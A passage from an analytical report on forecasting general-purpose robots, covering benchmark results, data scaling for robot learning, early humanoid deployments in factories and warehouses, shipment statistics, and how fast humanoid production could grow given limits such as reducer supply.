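To extrapolate progress, a forecaster needs results on the same tasks over several years. But companies tend to demonstrate new tasks with each new model, and researchers replace tests that have become too easy. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months, Scientific American reports, and Holson has since issued a harder set. This was real progress, and faster than Holson had predicted. But completing a challenge once is much easier than doing it reliably, and results on the new set can't be compared directly with results on the old one.

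Running the same test year after year also takes a lot of labor, because someone has to put every object back after each trial. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains one way to run fewer trials, which is to compare models in pairs and rank them as a chess federation ranks players. RoboArena, a shared testing service, does this on real robots. The ranking shows which model is better, but not whether either is good enough to buy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as RoboArena judges often left assigned evaluations unfinished, which could let a team skew the ranking by dropping comparisons that were going badly.

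The best success rate on RoboDojo's simulated tasks was 8.8% in July 2026. By 1 December it had risen to 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The success rate quadrupled in five months, but the failure rate fell by only 30%, from 91% to 64%.

These two figures lead to very different forecasts. If the success rate keeps rising by 27 percentage points every five months, it will reach 99% in about a year. If the failure rate keeps falling by 30% every five months, reaching 99% success will take almost five years. Two data points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right. The human experts succeeded only 76% of the time in the simulator, so 99% may not be possible there.

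Progress in simulation may also not carry over to real robots. One model ranked 17th in Chen and colleagues' simulated tests but second in their real ones. *X2Real* (2026) recommends using simulation alongside real trials, because the number of robots a laboratory has limits how many versions of a model it can compare.

### How performance grows with data

Each further cut in failures may also take more effort than the last. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) provides some of the best evidence. Its researchers recorded people using hand-held grippers to pour water and place a computer mouse on a mouse pad, in up to 32 places and with up to 32 objects. They trained separate models on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places or objects, then tested each model in new places or with new objects. Testers scored every step without choosing which model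 they were watching. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials.

Demonstrations in new places and with new objects kept improving the robots' performance, while further demonstrations in the same place barely helped beyond a certain point. Robots trained on demonstrations from 32 places, each with a different object, succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to get similar results on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers.

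The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law, so each tenfold cut in the shortfall multiplied the data needed by roughly the same factor. The researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many as the 32 that gave a score of about 0.9. If the same pattern continued, 0.999 would take about 44,000. Similarly, Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling new situations seems to take ten times more data.

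Later studies replaced demonstrations of a single task with broad video of people using their hands, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint.

| Study | Hours of human recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* (2026) | 1,000 to 20,000 | Prediction error fell steadily and real robots improved |
| *HumanScale* (2026) | 100 to 5,000 | Error fell on both familiar and new robot tasks |
| *Motus2* (2026) | 2,000 to 20,000 | Error fell steadily with two-camera video |
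| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) | 0 to 7,831 | Real-robot success rose at every step |

The error in the first three is the difference between the movements a model predicts and those in recordings it was not trained on. *HumanScale* fits it with the formula L = a − b ln(D), where L is the error, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of D lowers the error by the same amount, so going from 500,000 hours to a million lowers it only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The formula must fail when D is large enough, because it would give an error below zero, which is impossible.

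A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will fail less often at real tasks. *EgoScale* found that the error predicted real-robot performance well, but the 2024 study found that a similar measure often did not. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* avoids this problem by counting successes on real robots while holding the robot data and the amount of training fixed. It used only 20 trials on each of four tasks, so the size of each gain is uncertain, though four rises in a row would be unlikely by chance. None of these studies shows how much data it would take to raise a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% across hundreds of household tasks.

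### The dispute over data

Language models learned from text that people had already written. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out that robots have no similarly accessible record of how people handle objects. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg argues that, at recent rates of collection, robot data are about 100,000 years behind language data. If so, robots that learn as broadly as chatbots did could be very far off.

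However, a gap measured in years shrinks as data collection speeds up, and collecting data a thousand times faster would reduce 100,000 years to 100. Most earlier robot data came from teleoperation, which requires a robot for every hour recorded. Generalist instead gives people wearable pincers that record their movements as they work, and has collected more than half a million hours this way. A thousand people working full-time could record that much in about three months. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model called Dyna-2 that was trained on a million hours of human video.

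So far, the evidence suggests that human recordings can be a useful substitute for robot data. *HumanScale* found that human video could work better than the same number of hours of robot data for the first stage of training. GEN-1's initial training used no robot data.

Robots may also need less physical data because they can start from general knowledge. Holson gives the example of a model that has learned from text and pictures what a teapot is before it controls an arm. Physical Intelligence searched its data for the source of π0.7's skill with the air fryer and found only two of its own recordings of a robot handling one, plus some from a public dataset. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study in which a broadly trained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones.

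Simulation can provide more practice without physical robots, but it only approximates real contact. Generalist found that its GEN-1.5 model, which had never trained on simulated data, could do some simple tasks on a real robot when prompted with a demonstration recorded in a simulator.

Finally, robots can learn on the job. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises and its training favours whatever worked, to raise success rates and speed on real tasks. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most scaling laws don't describe robots that keep learning after deployment, so those laws may underestimate how much robots will improve. But a robot has to be good enough for someone to use before it can learn this way. Goldberg himself thinks conventional engineering could make robots that useful, and that their work would then supply the missing data.

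Given these replies, the 100,000-year figure is a poor forecast of the delay, but nobody knows how much data general-purpose manipulation still needs. Half a million hours of data and some tuning may be enough for a few simple factory tasks, while a home robot that must handle everything in a kitchen could need far more.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues that dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A film of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go but not how hard they squeeze or when the lid starts to slip. If Brooks is right, even a million hours of video could lack the most important information, and progress would have to wait for better sensors and recordings made with them.

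Holson held a similar view of some tasks until robots did them with cameras alone. He told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can show the rubber fingertips bending or a knife pressing into bread, and the model infers the force from that. He added that touch sensors are more expensive, more delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

RoboDojo's human operators completed all 18 tasks by controlling robot arms. Generalist says this kind of teleoperation usually gives the operator no sense of force. Robots can therefore do quite delicate work, such as plugging in a charger or capping a pen, with little or no sense of touch. But the operators had a lifetime of handling objects to help them interpret what they saw, so their success doesn't show that a network could learn the same judgment from video alone.

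The robots' test results don't rule out Brooks's argument. The best model succeeded on only 12% of RoboDojo's simulated precision tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to weak control of contact. Cameras also can't help with tasks like feeling for keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how well robots will do them without touch. Touch may be unnecessary for folding towels and packing boxes but essential for some repairs and personal care. In that case, the capability date would come years later for the jobs that need touch, and the robots that did them would need more expensive hands.

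### Would stronger general AI shorten the work?

Robotics already draws heavily on general AI. To make RT-2, released in July 2023, Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it to produce robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls this the field's GPT-3 moment, after the 2020 language model that first showed broad abilities. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 also builds on a general model, Google's open Gemma3. Runway's *Praxis-1* turns a model trained on video into a controller for real robots.

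Better general models could therefore give robots a better starting point. They could also plan long jobs, check whether each step had worked and write the software that robotics researchers need. In one test of such planning, people coached π0.7 through the air fryer task several times. Physical Intelligence then trained another model to give the instructions, and the robot did much better without a person's help.

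The counterargument is that robots fail mainly at movement, which general knowledge does little to improve. In Anthropic's tests, even the best general models slightly lowered a robot model's overall performance when they supervised it, although they helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. Chen and colleagues found that strong language and vision abilities often did not lead to correct actions. A large general model that takes a second to answer can direct the work, but it is also too slow to control the fingers, since GEN-1.5 issues movements 100 times a second.

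Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on recordings of physical work, which also suggests that robotics could advance without much help from chatbots. If this approach works best, the supply of such recordings will matter more than the next language model. But robots may improve whenever general models do if building on those models works better.

Even people who expect robots to follow the path of language models disagree about how far robots have come. Lee dates robotics' GPT-3 moment to 2023, while Generalist compares its own 2026 models with GPT-3. Language models took about five years to get from GPT-3 to capable coding agents. If robots progress at the same pace, they would reach the equivalent stage around 2028 by Lee's dating or around 2031 by Generalist's.

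Much stronger AI might speed up all the work done on a computer, such as designing better training methods, simulators and hands. It would save less time on physical tests. A company with 100 robots could do 3,000 one-minute trials in half an hour, but the same robots would need about three weeks to find a dangerous fault that occurs once in a million operations. A durability test that runs a new hand for 4,000 hours takes more than five months, unless engineers can find a reliable way to wear the hand out faster.

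## What robots at work show

A robot that does well in a laboratory may still cost its owner more than it saves. Workplace records can show whether employers found a robot worth having, but few exist so far. Most humanoids go to buyers who do not use them to save on wages, and makers rarely publish all the figures needed to calculate whether a robot breaks even.

### How many humanoids companies ship

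Three research firms counted the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and the highest total is almost a third above the lowest. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's figures, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports those of Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint's figures are from *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026). All numbers in the table are approximate.

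| Research firm | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Counterpoint | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |

IDC has the highest total even though it credits Unitree with the fewest robots, so it differs from the others mainly in its count for smaller makers. Some of these makers build robots with two arms on a wheeled base, and the research firms may disagree about which of these robots count as humanoids. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives the same total as Counterpoint but may be repeating Counterpoint's figure. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a Chinese industry alliance, which claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

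Counts of robots can differ even for one company. In January 2026 the research firm Omdia put Unitree's shipments for 2025 at 4,200, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that Unitree announced more than 5,500 shipments, while the company's prospectus lists 5,215 robots sold. A robot can leave the factory before the company records a sale, and some robots never have an outside buyer. An article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) notes that Morgan Stanley's forecasts leave out prototypes, trials before an order and robots used by their makers. If a maker moved 500 robots into its own training centre, they could appear in one count but not another.

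These differences matter little for an experience curve. If two estimates of cumulative production differ by a third, they are less than half a doubling apart, which changes the predicted cost by about 8% at a 20% learning rate. All three firms agree that shipments grew roughly four- or fivefold in a year. Growth continued in the third quarter. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids that quarter, by Counterpoint's count. The average for the first two quarters was about 11,000.

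### What buyers do with them

In Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year, only 18% of humanoids went to factories and warehouses (13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics). Another 19% went to reception and other service work, including unstaffed pharmacies. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. IDC uses slightly different categories but also finds that most humanoids, 69%, went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres.

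Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both, since it classifies more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", but it may be using wider categories. A company that rents out a dancing robot for shop openings is a commercial customer, but Counterpoint would probably count the robot as entertainment.

Sales for these purposes are weak evidence about the break-even date. A theatre that hires a humanoid is paying for novelty, which may wear off as humanoids become common. A university may buy one with a research grant, and it is worth the price if it leads to good papers, even if it never does useful work. Data-collection centres, where each robot creates work for the person who steers it, buy robots because they expect later ones to be useful. Their orders could shrink quickly if investors or governments lost that confidence.

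Public money also supports the industry. Fortune (2026) describes "massive state support" for Chinese robot startups, and Chinese companies made at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Most of the customers were Chinese too, 78% by IDC's count and more than 85% by Smart Analytics Global's. American buyers may find it hard to buy Chinese robots. TechRepublic reports that new US rules generally bar the sale of new foreign-made models of advanced robots, although already approved models can still be sold.

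Practical uses are nevertheless growing fast. Shipments outside IDC's laboratory and exhibition group rose in one year from roughly 800 robots to nearly 8,000, or from about 16% of the total to 31%, while total shipments grew more than fivefold. Many of these robots went to shops and tourist sites, where a robot may mostly talk and point. Counterpoint Research forecast in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of installations in 2027. Their share would have to quadruple from its early 2026 level, but the third quarter's growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues.

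### Figure's robots at BMW

Counterpoint's 18% amounts to about 4,000 humanoids in factories and warehouses, and only a few of those sites have published what their robots did. One of the fuller accounts comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 humanoids, from the Californian company Figure, worked there during an 11-month pilot. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, and a conventional robot arm then welded them.

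Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 running hours and 90,000 parts. The hours add up to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for a single robot. Each cycle used three parts, so the robots averaged about 24 cycles per running hour. The job called for one cycle every 84 seconds, or about 43 an hour. The robots may have worked faster than their average suggests, because the running hours could include tests and time spent waiting for the line.

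Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct cycles per shift and no interventions, but it did not publish the results. A full shift at the required speed has about 430 cycles, so a robot could misplace parts four times and still meet the accuracy target, but it would miss the intervention target if a person had to fix any of those mistakes.

The pilot almost certainly did not save enough in wages to cover its cost. At $30 an hour, 1,250 hours of a person's work costs $37,500. Rivière and Denain list the newer Figure 03 at $130,000, and Figure retired the older robots after the pilot. Figure mostly gained knowledge. For example, the forearm broke down more than any other part, so engineers removed a circuit board and some moving cables from the wrist of the next model.

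BMW's later decisions are more informative than the totals. The BMW Group first tested Figure 02 for several weeks in 2024, then ran the longer pilot. It now plans to use Figure 03 to take unsorted parts out of large bins and place them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A reporter watched the robot do this, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, and BMW says the task is common in its logistics. BMW has seen how the robots fail and still wants to continue, which is a good sign. But this does not show that a humanoid loaded sheet metal more cheaply than a person, because the new job is different and a large carmaker can afford another experiment.

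### Totes, boxes and towels

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a longer commercial record. It carries plastic storage boxes, called totes, for the logistics company GXO at a warehouse in Georgia. GXO signed a multi-year contract in 2024 to pay for the robots as a service. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the warehouse.

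This total averages roughly 270 totes per working day over about 17 months. A person moving one every 30 seconds would finish that many in less than two and a half hours. The robots probably moved far more per day towards the end than at the start, but the total alone doesn't show whether they now keep up with a person or how often someone has to help them. Edwards, whose company sells a rival kind of warehouse robot, accepts that Agility's humanoids have had "proven results in the warehouse".

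Robots with other shapes have stronger records, and even a very expensive one can pay for itself if its job is simple enough to do quickly. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, works in warehouses for the clothing company Gap. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000 and report that it appears to work faster than people, although an employee has to bring it to each container. At $400,000, with the other inputs the same as in the earlier factory example, it would cost about $39 per running hour. If nearly all its work is acceptable, it would break even with a worker who costs $30 an hour by unloading 1.3 times as fast.

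Amazon's Vulcan, the arm that picks and stows warehouse goods at close to human speed, is also useful evidence because Amazon both develops it and employs the people who would otherwise do the work, so Amazon bears the loss if the robot costs more than it saves. But no outside customer has to decide whether to renew a contract, and the reliability figure of over 99% for such robots comes from interviews, not a published log. About a year before Rivière and Denain's survey, Amazon still officially described Vulcan as a beta version.

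Laundry gives the clearest output figures. At Monster Laundry, DYNA's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check. A single robot working around the clock would have had to fold one every 39 seconds. In its 24-hour napkin test, DYNA's robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so the laundry used either several robots or much faster ones. Its costs depend on which, because it has to pay for each robot.

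The value of the work is easier to estimate. If a person folds a towel in 12 seconds and costs $20 an hour, folding 200,000 towels takes about 670 hours and costs about $13,300. The laundry could pay at most about $4,400 a month for all the robots, their upkeep and any human help. That could cover a few cheap robots but not a full-time technician. The 99% refers to finished towels, so a towel that a person untangled halfway through could still pass. A failed towel costs little because someone can fold it again.

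### Two Chinese factories

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. It claims they are 99% reliable and as fast as people. That would be impressive, because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. But at one connector a minute, such a robot would fail about every 100 minutes, so someone would still have to be nearby.

China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) gives AgiBot's account of testing eight robots for six days in June 2026 on a tablet production line in Nanchang owned by the manufacturer Longcheer. The robots ran day and night, loading, unloading and moving products with an accuracy of one millimetre. Their combined running time was about 1,150 hours, almost as much as Figure's robots logged during their whole time at BMW.

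AgiBot reports a 100% success rate, but for telling good products from faulty ones, not for handling them. The company doesn't say how fast the robots worked compared with a person or how often people had to intervene. Six days is also too short to show much about wear. Counterpoint later reported that AgiBot had installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer and at the car-parts maker Joyson, which suggests Longcheer was satisfied with the results.

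The setup times may be the most useful figures from this test. AgiBot says the first workstation took about four months to set up and each further copy took one to two weeks. If an engineering team costs $50,000 a month, setup would cost about $200,000 for the first workstation and $12,000 to $25,000 for each copy. A large factory could spread the initial $200,000 across fifty identical workstations, while a small firm with one workstation would have to recover the full amount from it.

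Factories' willingness to buy is harder to judge from makers' plans. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. By Counterpoint's count, it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, nearly as many as Counterpoint projects for the whole world. Yet Zhan Kun, a senior AgiBot executive, says adoption is limited mainly by the difficulty of finding uses that make commercial sense, not by the ability to build robots. His statement deserves more weight than the sales targets because an executive with robots to sell has little reason to invent such a problem.

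### Remote operators in homes and offices

Home robots have the weakest records. No public log shows how much 1X's NEO does without its remote operators. When Rivière and Denain examined a demonstration of NEO watering plants, the robot did not appear to be acting autonomously.

Loki Robotics' wheeled, one-armed robots clean offices and campuses. They provide some evidence about home robots because they do many of the same chores. Loki says they have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, though remote operators had to help with many unusual situations. In a demonstration of taking out rubbish, the robot was about ten times slower than a person. At that speed, it would do about 48 minutes' worth of human work in an eight-hour shift. If an operator had to control it for a tenth of the shift, which is also 48 minutes, it would save no human labour.

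The same reasoning applies to any robot with remote operators. In the break-even formula, each running hour produces v·q hours of human work and uses s hours of a person's time, so the robot saves labour only if s is smaller than v·q. The home robot in the earlier example works at a quarter of human speed with 90% of its work acceptable, so s must be below 22.5%. An operator who controls NEO for half of its running time would therefore put in more than twice as many hours as the customer gets back, unless NEO is much faster than the robot in that example.

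A customer might still be pleased with the robot, and the recordings may help 1X train a model that needs less human assistance. But a renewed subscription would show only that the household likes the service at that price. To judge whether home robots are close to break-even, a forecaster would need to know how much of the robots' running time involves an operator, as well as the number of customers.

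### The robots firms already use

Humanoids are a small addition to a large stock of more specialized machines. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.66 million in operation. At the rate of the first half of 2026, about 8,000 humanoids a year would go to factories and warehouses, equal to 1.5% of the industrial robots installed in 2024. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy.

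These machines spread because each does a job that engineers could simplify. Staples, for example, replaced conveyors with robots that transport goods at its largest Canadian fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of the company's online orders in the country. Such purchases show that firms will buy robots in large numbers when the savings are clear, so a general dislike of robots is probably not holding humanoids back. The existing machines also reduce demand from some of the best potential customers for humanoids, because a busy warehouse may already have automated its simplest and most repetitive work.

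Even so, most firms have no robots. The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which collected answers from more than 300,000 firms, found that about 2% used them. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found in 2018 that 7% of firms with at least ten employees used robots, compared with 25% of large firms. The American survey includes very small firms, which explains part of the difference. Both surveys predate robot foundation models, but nearly all robots in use today are still of the older, narrower kinds.

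Small firms may have too little work to justify a robot, as small farms did with the reaper. A general-purpose robot could get enough hours of work in a small workshop by switching between jobs, but the deployments described here don't test this, because nearly all of them gave the robot one job at a large site.

### Pilots that nobody hears about

Makers and customers choose which pilots to publicise. Suppose 50 firms try a humanoid, 40 send it back without saying so and 10 announce a success. Someone who reads only the announcements would see only successes, although four out of five trials failed. Nobody publishes a list of all pilots, so the true success rate can't be calculated. The unreported failures may also be the most informative trials, since they would show whether price, speed or reliability was the problem.

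When a purchase is subsidized, it may not show that robots have reached break-even. If a local government paid half the installed cost in the earlier factory example, the owner's cost per human-equivalent hour would fall from $22 to $17. A factory that pays its workers $20 an hour would then have reason to buy, but it would stop buying when the subsidy ended. Publicity can also lead companies to buy robots before break-even. A carmaker may value the news coverage of its first humanoid more than the wages it saves, but it will get little coverage for its hundredth.

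Later orders are therefore better evidence than first ones, especially if the customer pays full price and orders enough robots to change its wage bill. But they show only that a robot is economical for a certain job at a certain kind of site. DYNA's success with towels would not help a household whose laundry includes inside-out T-shirts, which Physical Intelligence's robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold. AgiBot's one to two weeks is likewise the time needed to copy a workstation. For general-purpose robots, it would be more useful to know how long the same machine takes to learn a different job in the same factory, and how much work an engineer has to do to make that possible.

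## How fast production could grow once robots are useful

If a robot proved useful in these pilots and thousands of firms wanted it at once, its makers would still have to build enough of them. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI published a detailed estimate of how long that could take. They assume that money is no obstacle and that ordinary managers, engineers and workers run the expansion.

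### Where production starts

By one estimate, companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Companies also made about 570,000 robot arms, but arm production doubles only every eight years. Humanoid output would reach a million a year in three years if it kept doubling every six months, but it would take almost fifty years if it grew as slowly as arm production.

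Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière call highly speculative. Doubling is easy when it means a few thousand more robots, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, a doubling every ten months, because firms buy those for inspection and security. They still give the humanoid trend some weight, since makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. Growth may already be slowing a little. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, while the trend implies 64,000 for the full year.

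### What happened when demand jumped

A robot that could do most manual work would cause a sudden jump in demand. To see how manufacturers respond to such jumps, Denain and Rivière compared yearly output growth before and after six wartime shocks. In the table, 2× means that output doubled each year, and the last column divides growth after the shock by growth before it.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
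|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber, the highest case, and drones, the lowest. Applied to robots, this range implies that production of robot arms and other mature types might double every 10 to 16 months.

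The range is harder to apply to humanoids because their production is already growing fast. If it were doubling every nine months when the shock came, it would be growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year, and the top rate is higher than any in the table. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more investment than any of these products did.

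### Building the factories

Car plants are a reasonable guide to how long a robot factory takes to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for China if demand is huge. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a carmaker can refit an existing one in six to ten months.

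Tesla has since tried this in Fremont, California. According to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), Tesla planned to build its last Model S and Model X cars in early May. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that by late October the company had started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in the same space. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but chief executive Elon Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate.

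The conversion therefore took less than six months, but supplying the line with parts may take much longer. On Tesla's (2026) second-quarter earnings call, Musk said that an electric car could use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and glass, whereas Optimus had no supply chain. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, the robot has about 10,000 parts, and whichever part is in shortest supply limits output. The hands are still the hardest to make.

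Assembly itself can speed up very quickly. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT raised its daily capacity from 10 humanoids to 240 in 37 days. Running every day, that line could build about 88,000 a year, more than five times the world's output in 2025.

Floor space shouldn't be a serious limit either. UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is about 0.07 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assumed. At 0.09, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

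Manufacturers have already built some of this capacity ahead of demand. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the Liuzhou plant could make several times as many in the same period. With this spare capacity, production could increase sooner after a breakthrough, provided the robots people wanted were similar to the ones the plant was built to make.

### The shortage of gearboxes

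Most parts of a humanoid would not run short. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and even a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit Denain and Rivière found is the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes in the joints. Their typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places like the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought all of them.

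Other parts would become scarce soon afterwards. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require more of ten kinds of part than the world now produces, although the true supply of some is probably larger than published figures suggest.

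Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. Reducers must be accurate to a few micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese suppliers are expanding aggressively. Market figures fit the lower estimate. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts Chinese sales of harmonic reducers, a compact type, at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and an expected 4.8 billion in 2026. Five years of growth at that rate would roughly triple sales, though unit sales could rise faster if prices fell.

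There are also signs that supply can grow much faster. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. A million joints would be enough for about 33,000 robots with 30 joints each. The parts maker Schaeffler told Science and Technology Daily that it now makes one reducer component by stamping metal, which is much faster than the machining the industry normally uses. But it added that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble.

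Better hands could cancel out these gains. Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that if other makers copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Makers might avoid this increase by using simple grippers, which Physical Intelligence's robots have used for quite precise tasks.

### From a shock in 2027 to output in 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck, especially with reducers.

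The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The first three rows apply growth rates to the starting figure of 200,000, and the others multiply the current reducer limit of 500,000.

| Assumption | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Three years of growth at the wartime-style rate | 9–34 million |
| The same, but the first year goes on building factories | 2.5–6 million |
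| No shock, and output keeps doubling every nine months | 3.2 million |
| Reducer output grows fourfold | at most 2 million |
| Reducer output grows tenfold | at most 5 million |
| Reducer output grows thirtyfold | at most 15 million |
| Thirtyfold, but each robot needs three times as many | at most 5 million |

The growth rate of reducer supply changes the result most, from 2 million to 15 million. Losing a year matters nearly as much because it removes a year of very fast growth. The third row gives reason for caution about the starting trend, since continuing to double every nine months without a breakthrough would produce slightly more robots than the range Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a breakthrough.

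These are yearly production rates, which differ from the number of robots in use. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 to 7 million a year, companies would have built about 6 million humanoids by the end of 2030. Billions of people do physical work, so even if each robot did one person's full-time job, the robots would do well under 1% of that work.

### A billion robots from car factories

In the same post as his cost estimate, Todd estimated far higher output. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If carmakers switched to 80-kilogram robots and managed half as much output by weight, they could make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the switch might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

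Todd starts from the total capacity of a related industry, whereas Denain and Rivière start from the robot's parts and how long it takes to make more of them. Weight is a doubtful measure of what a factory can do, since pressing a car door is a very different process from cutting a small gear. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual output. Denain and Rivière also find that car plants and humanoid plants make about the same number of machines per square foot, so converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. More shifts or denser layouts could raise that considerably.

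Car suppliers could still help with the missing parts. An executive at the Chinese carmaker Chery told Tao and Zhang that about 70% of car-making capability carries over to robots, mainly in the supply chain. Chery also sells robots, so he has a reason to be optimistic.

Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because they cover different periods. Todd allows up to five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If output reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and kept growing 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, it would be about 120 to 300 million two years later. Todd also acknowledged the main weakness of his estimate, which is that a particular part, such as a sensor, might hold production back. He calculated that if car factories turned out to be unusable and output doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years.

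### Ten to twenty years from a prototype

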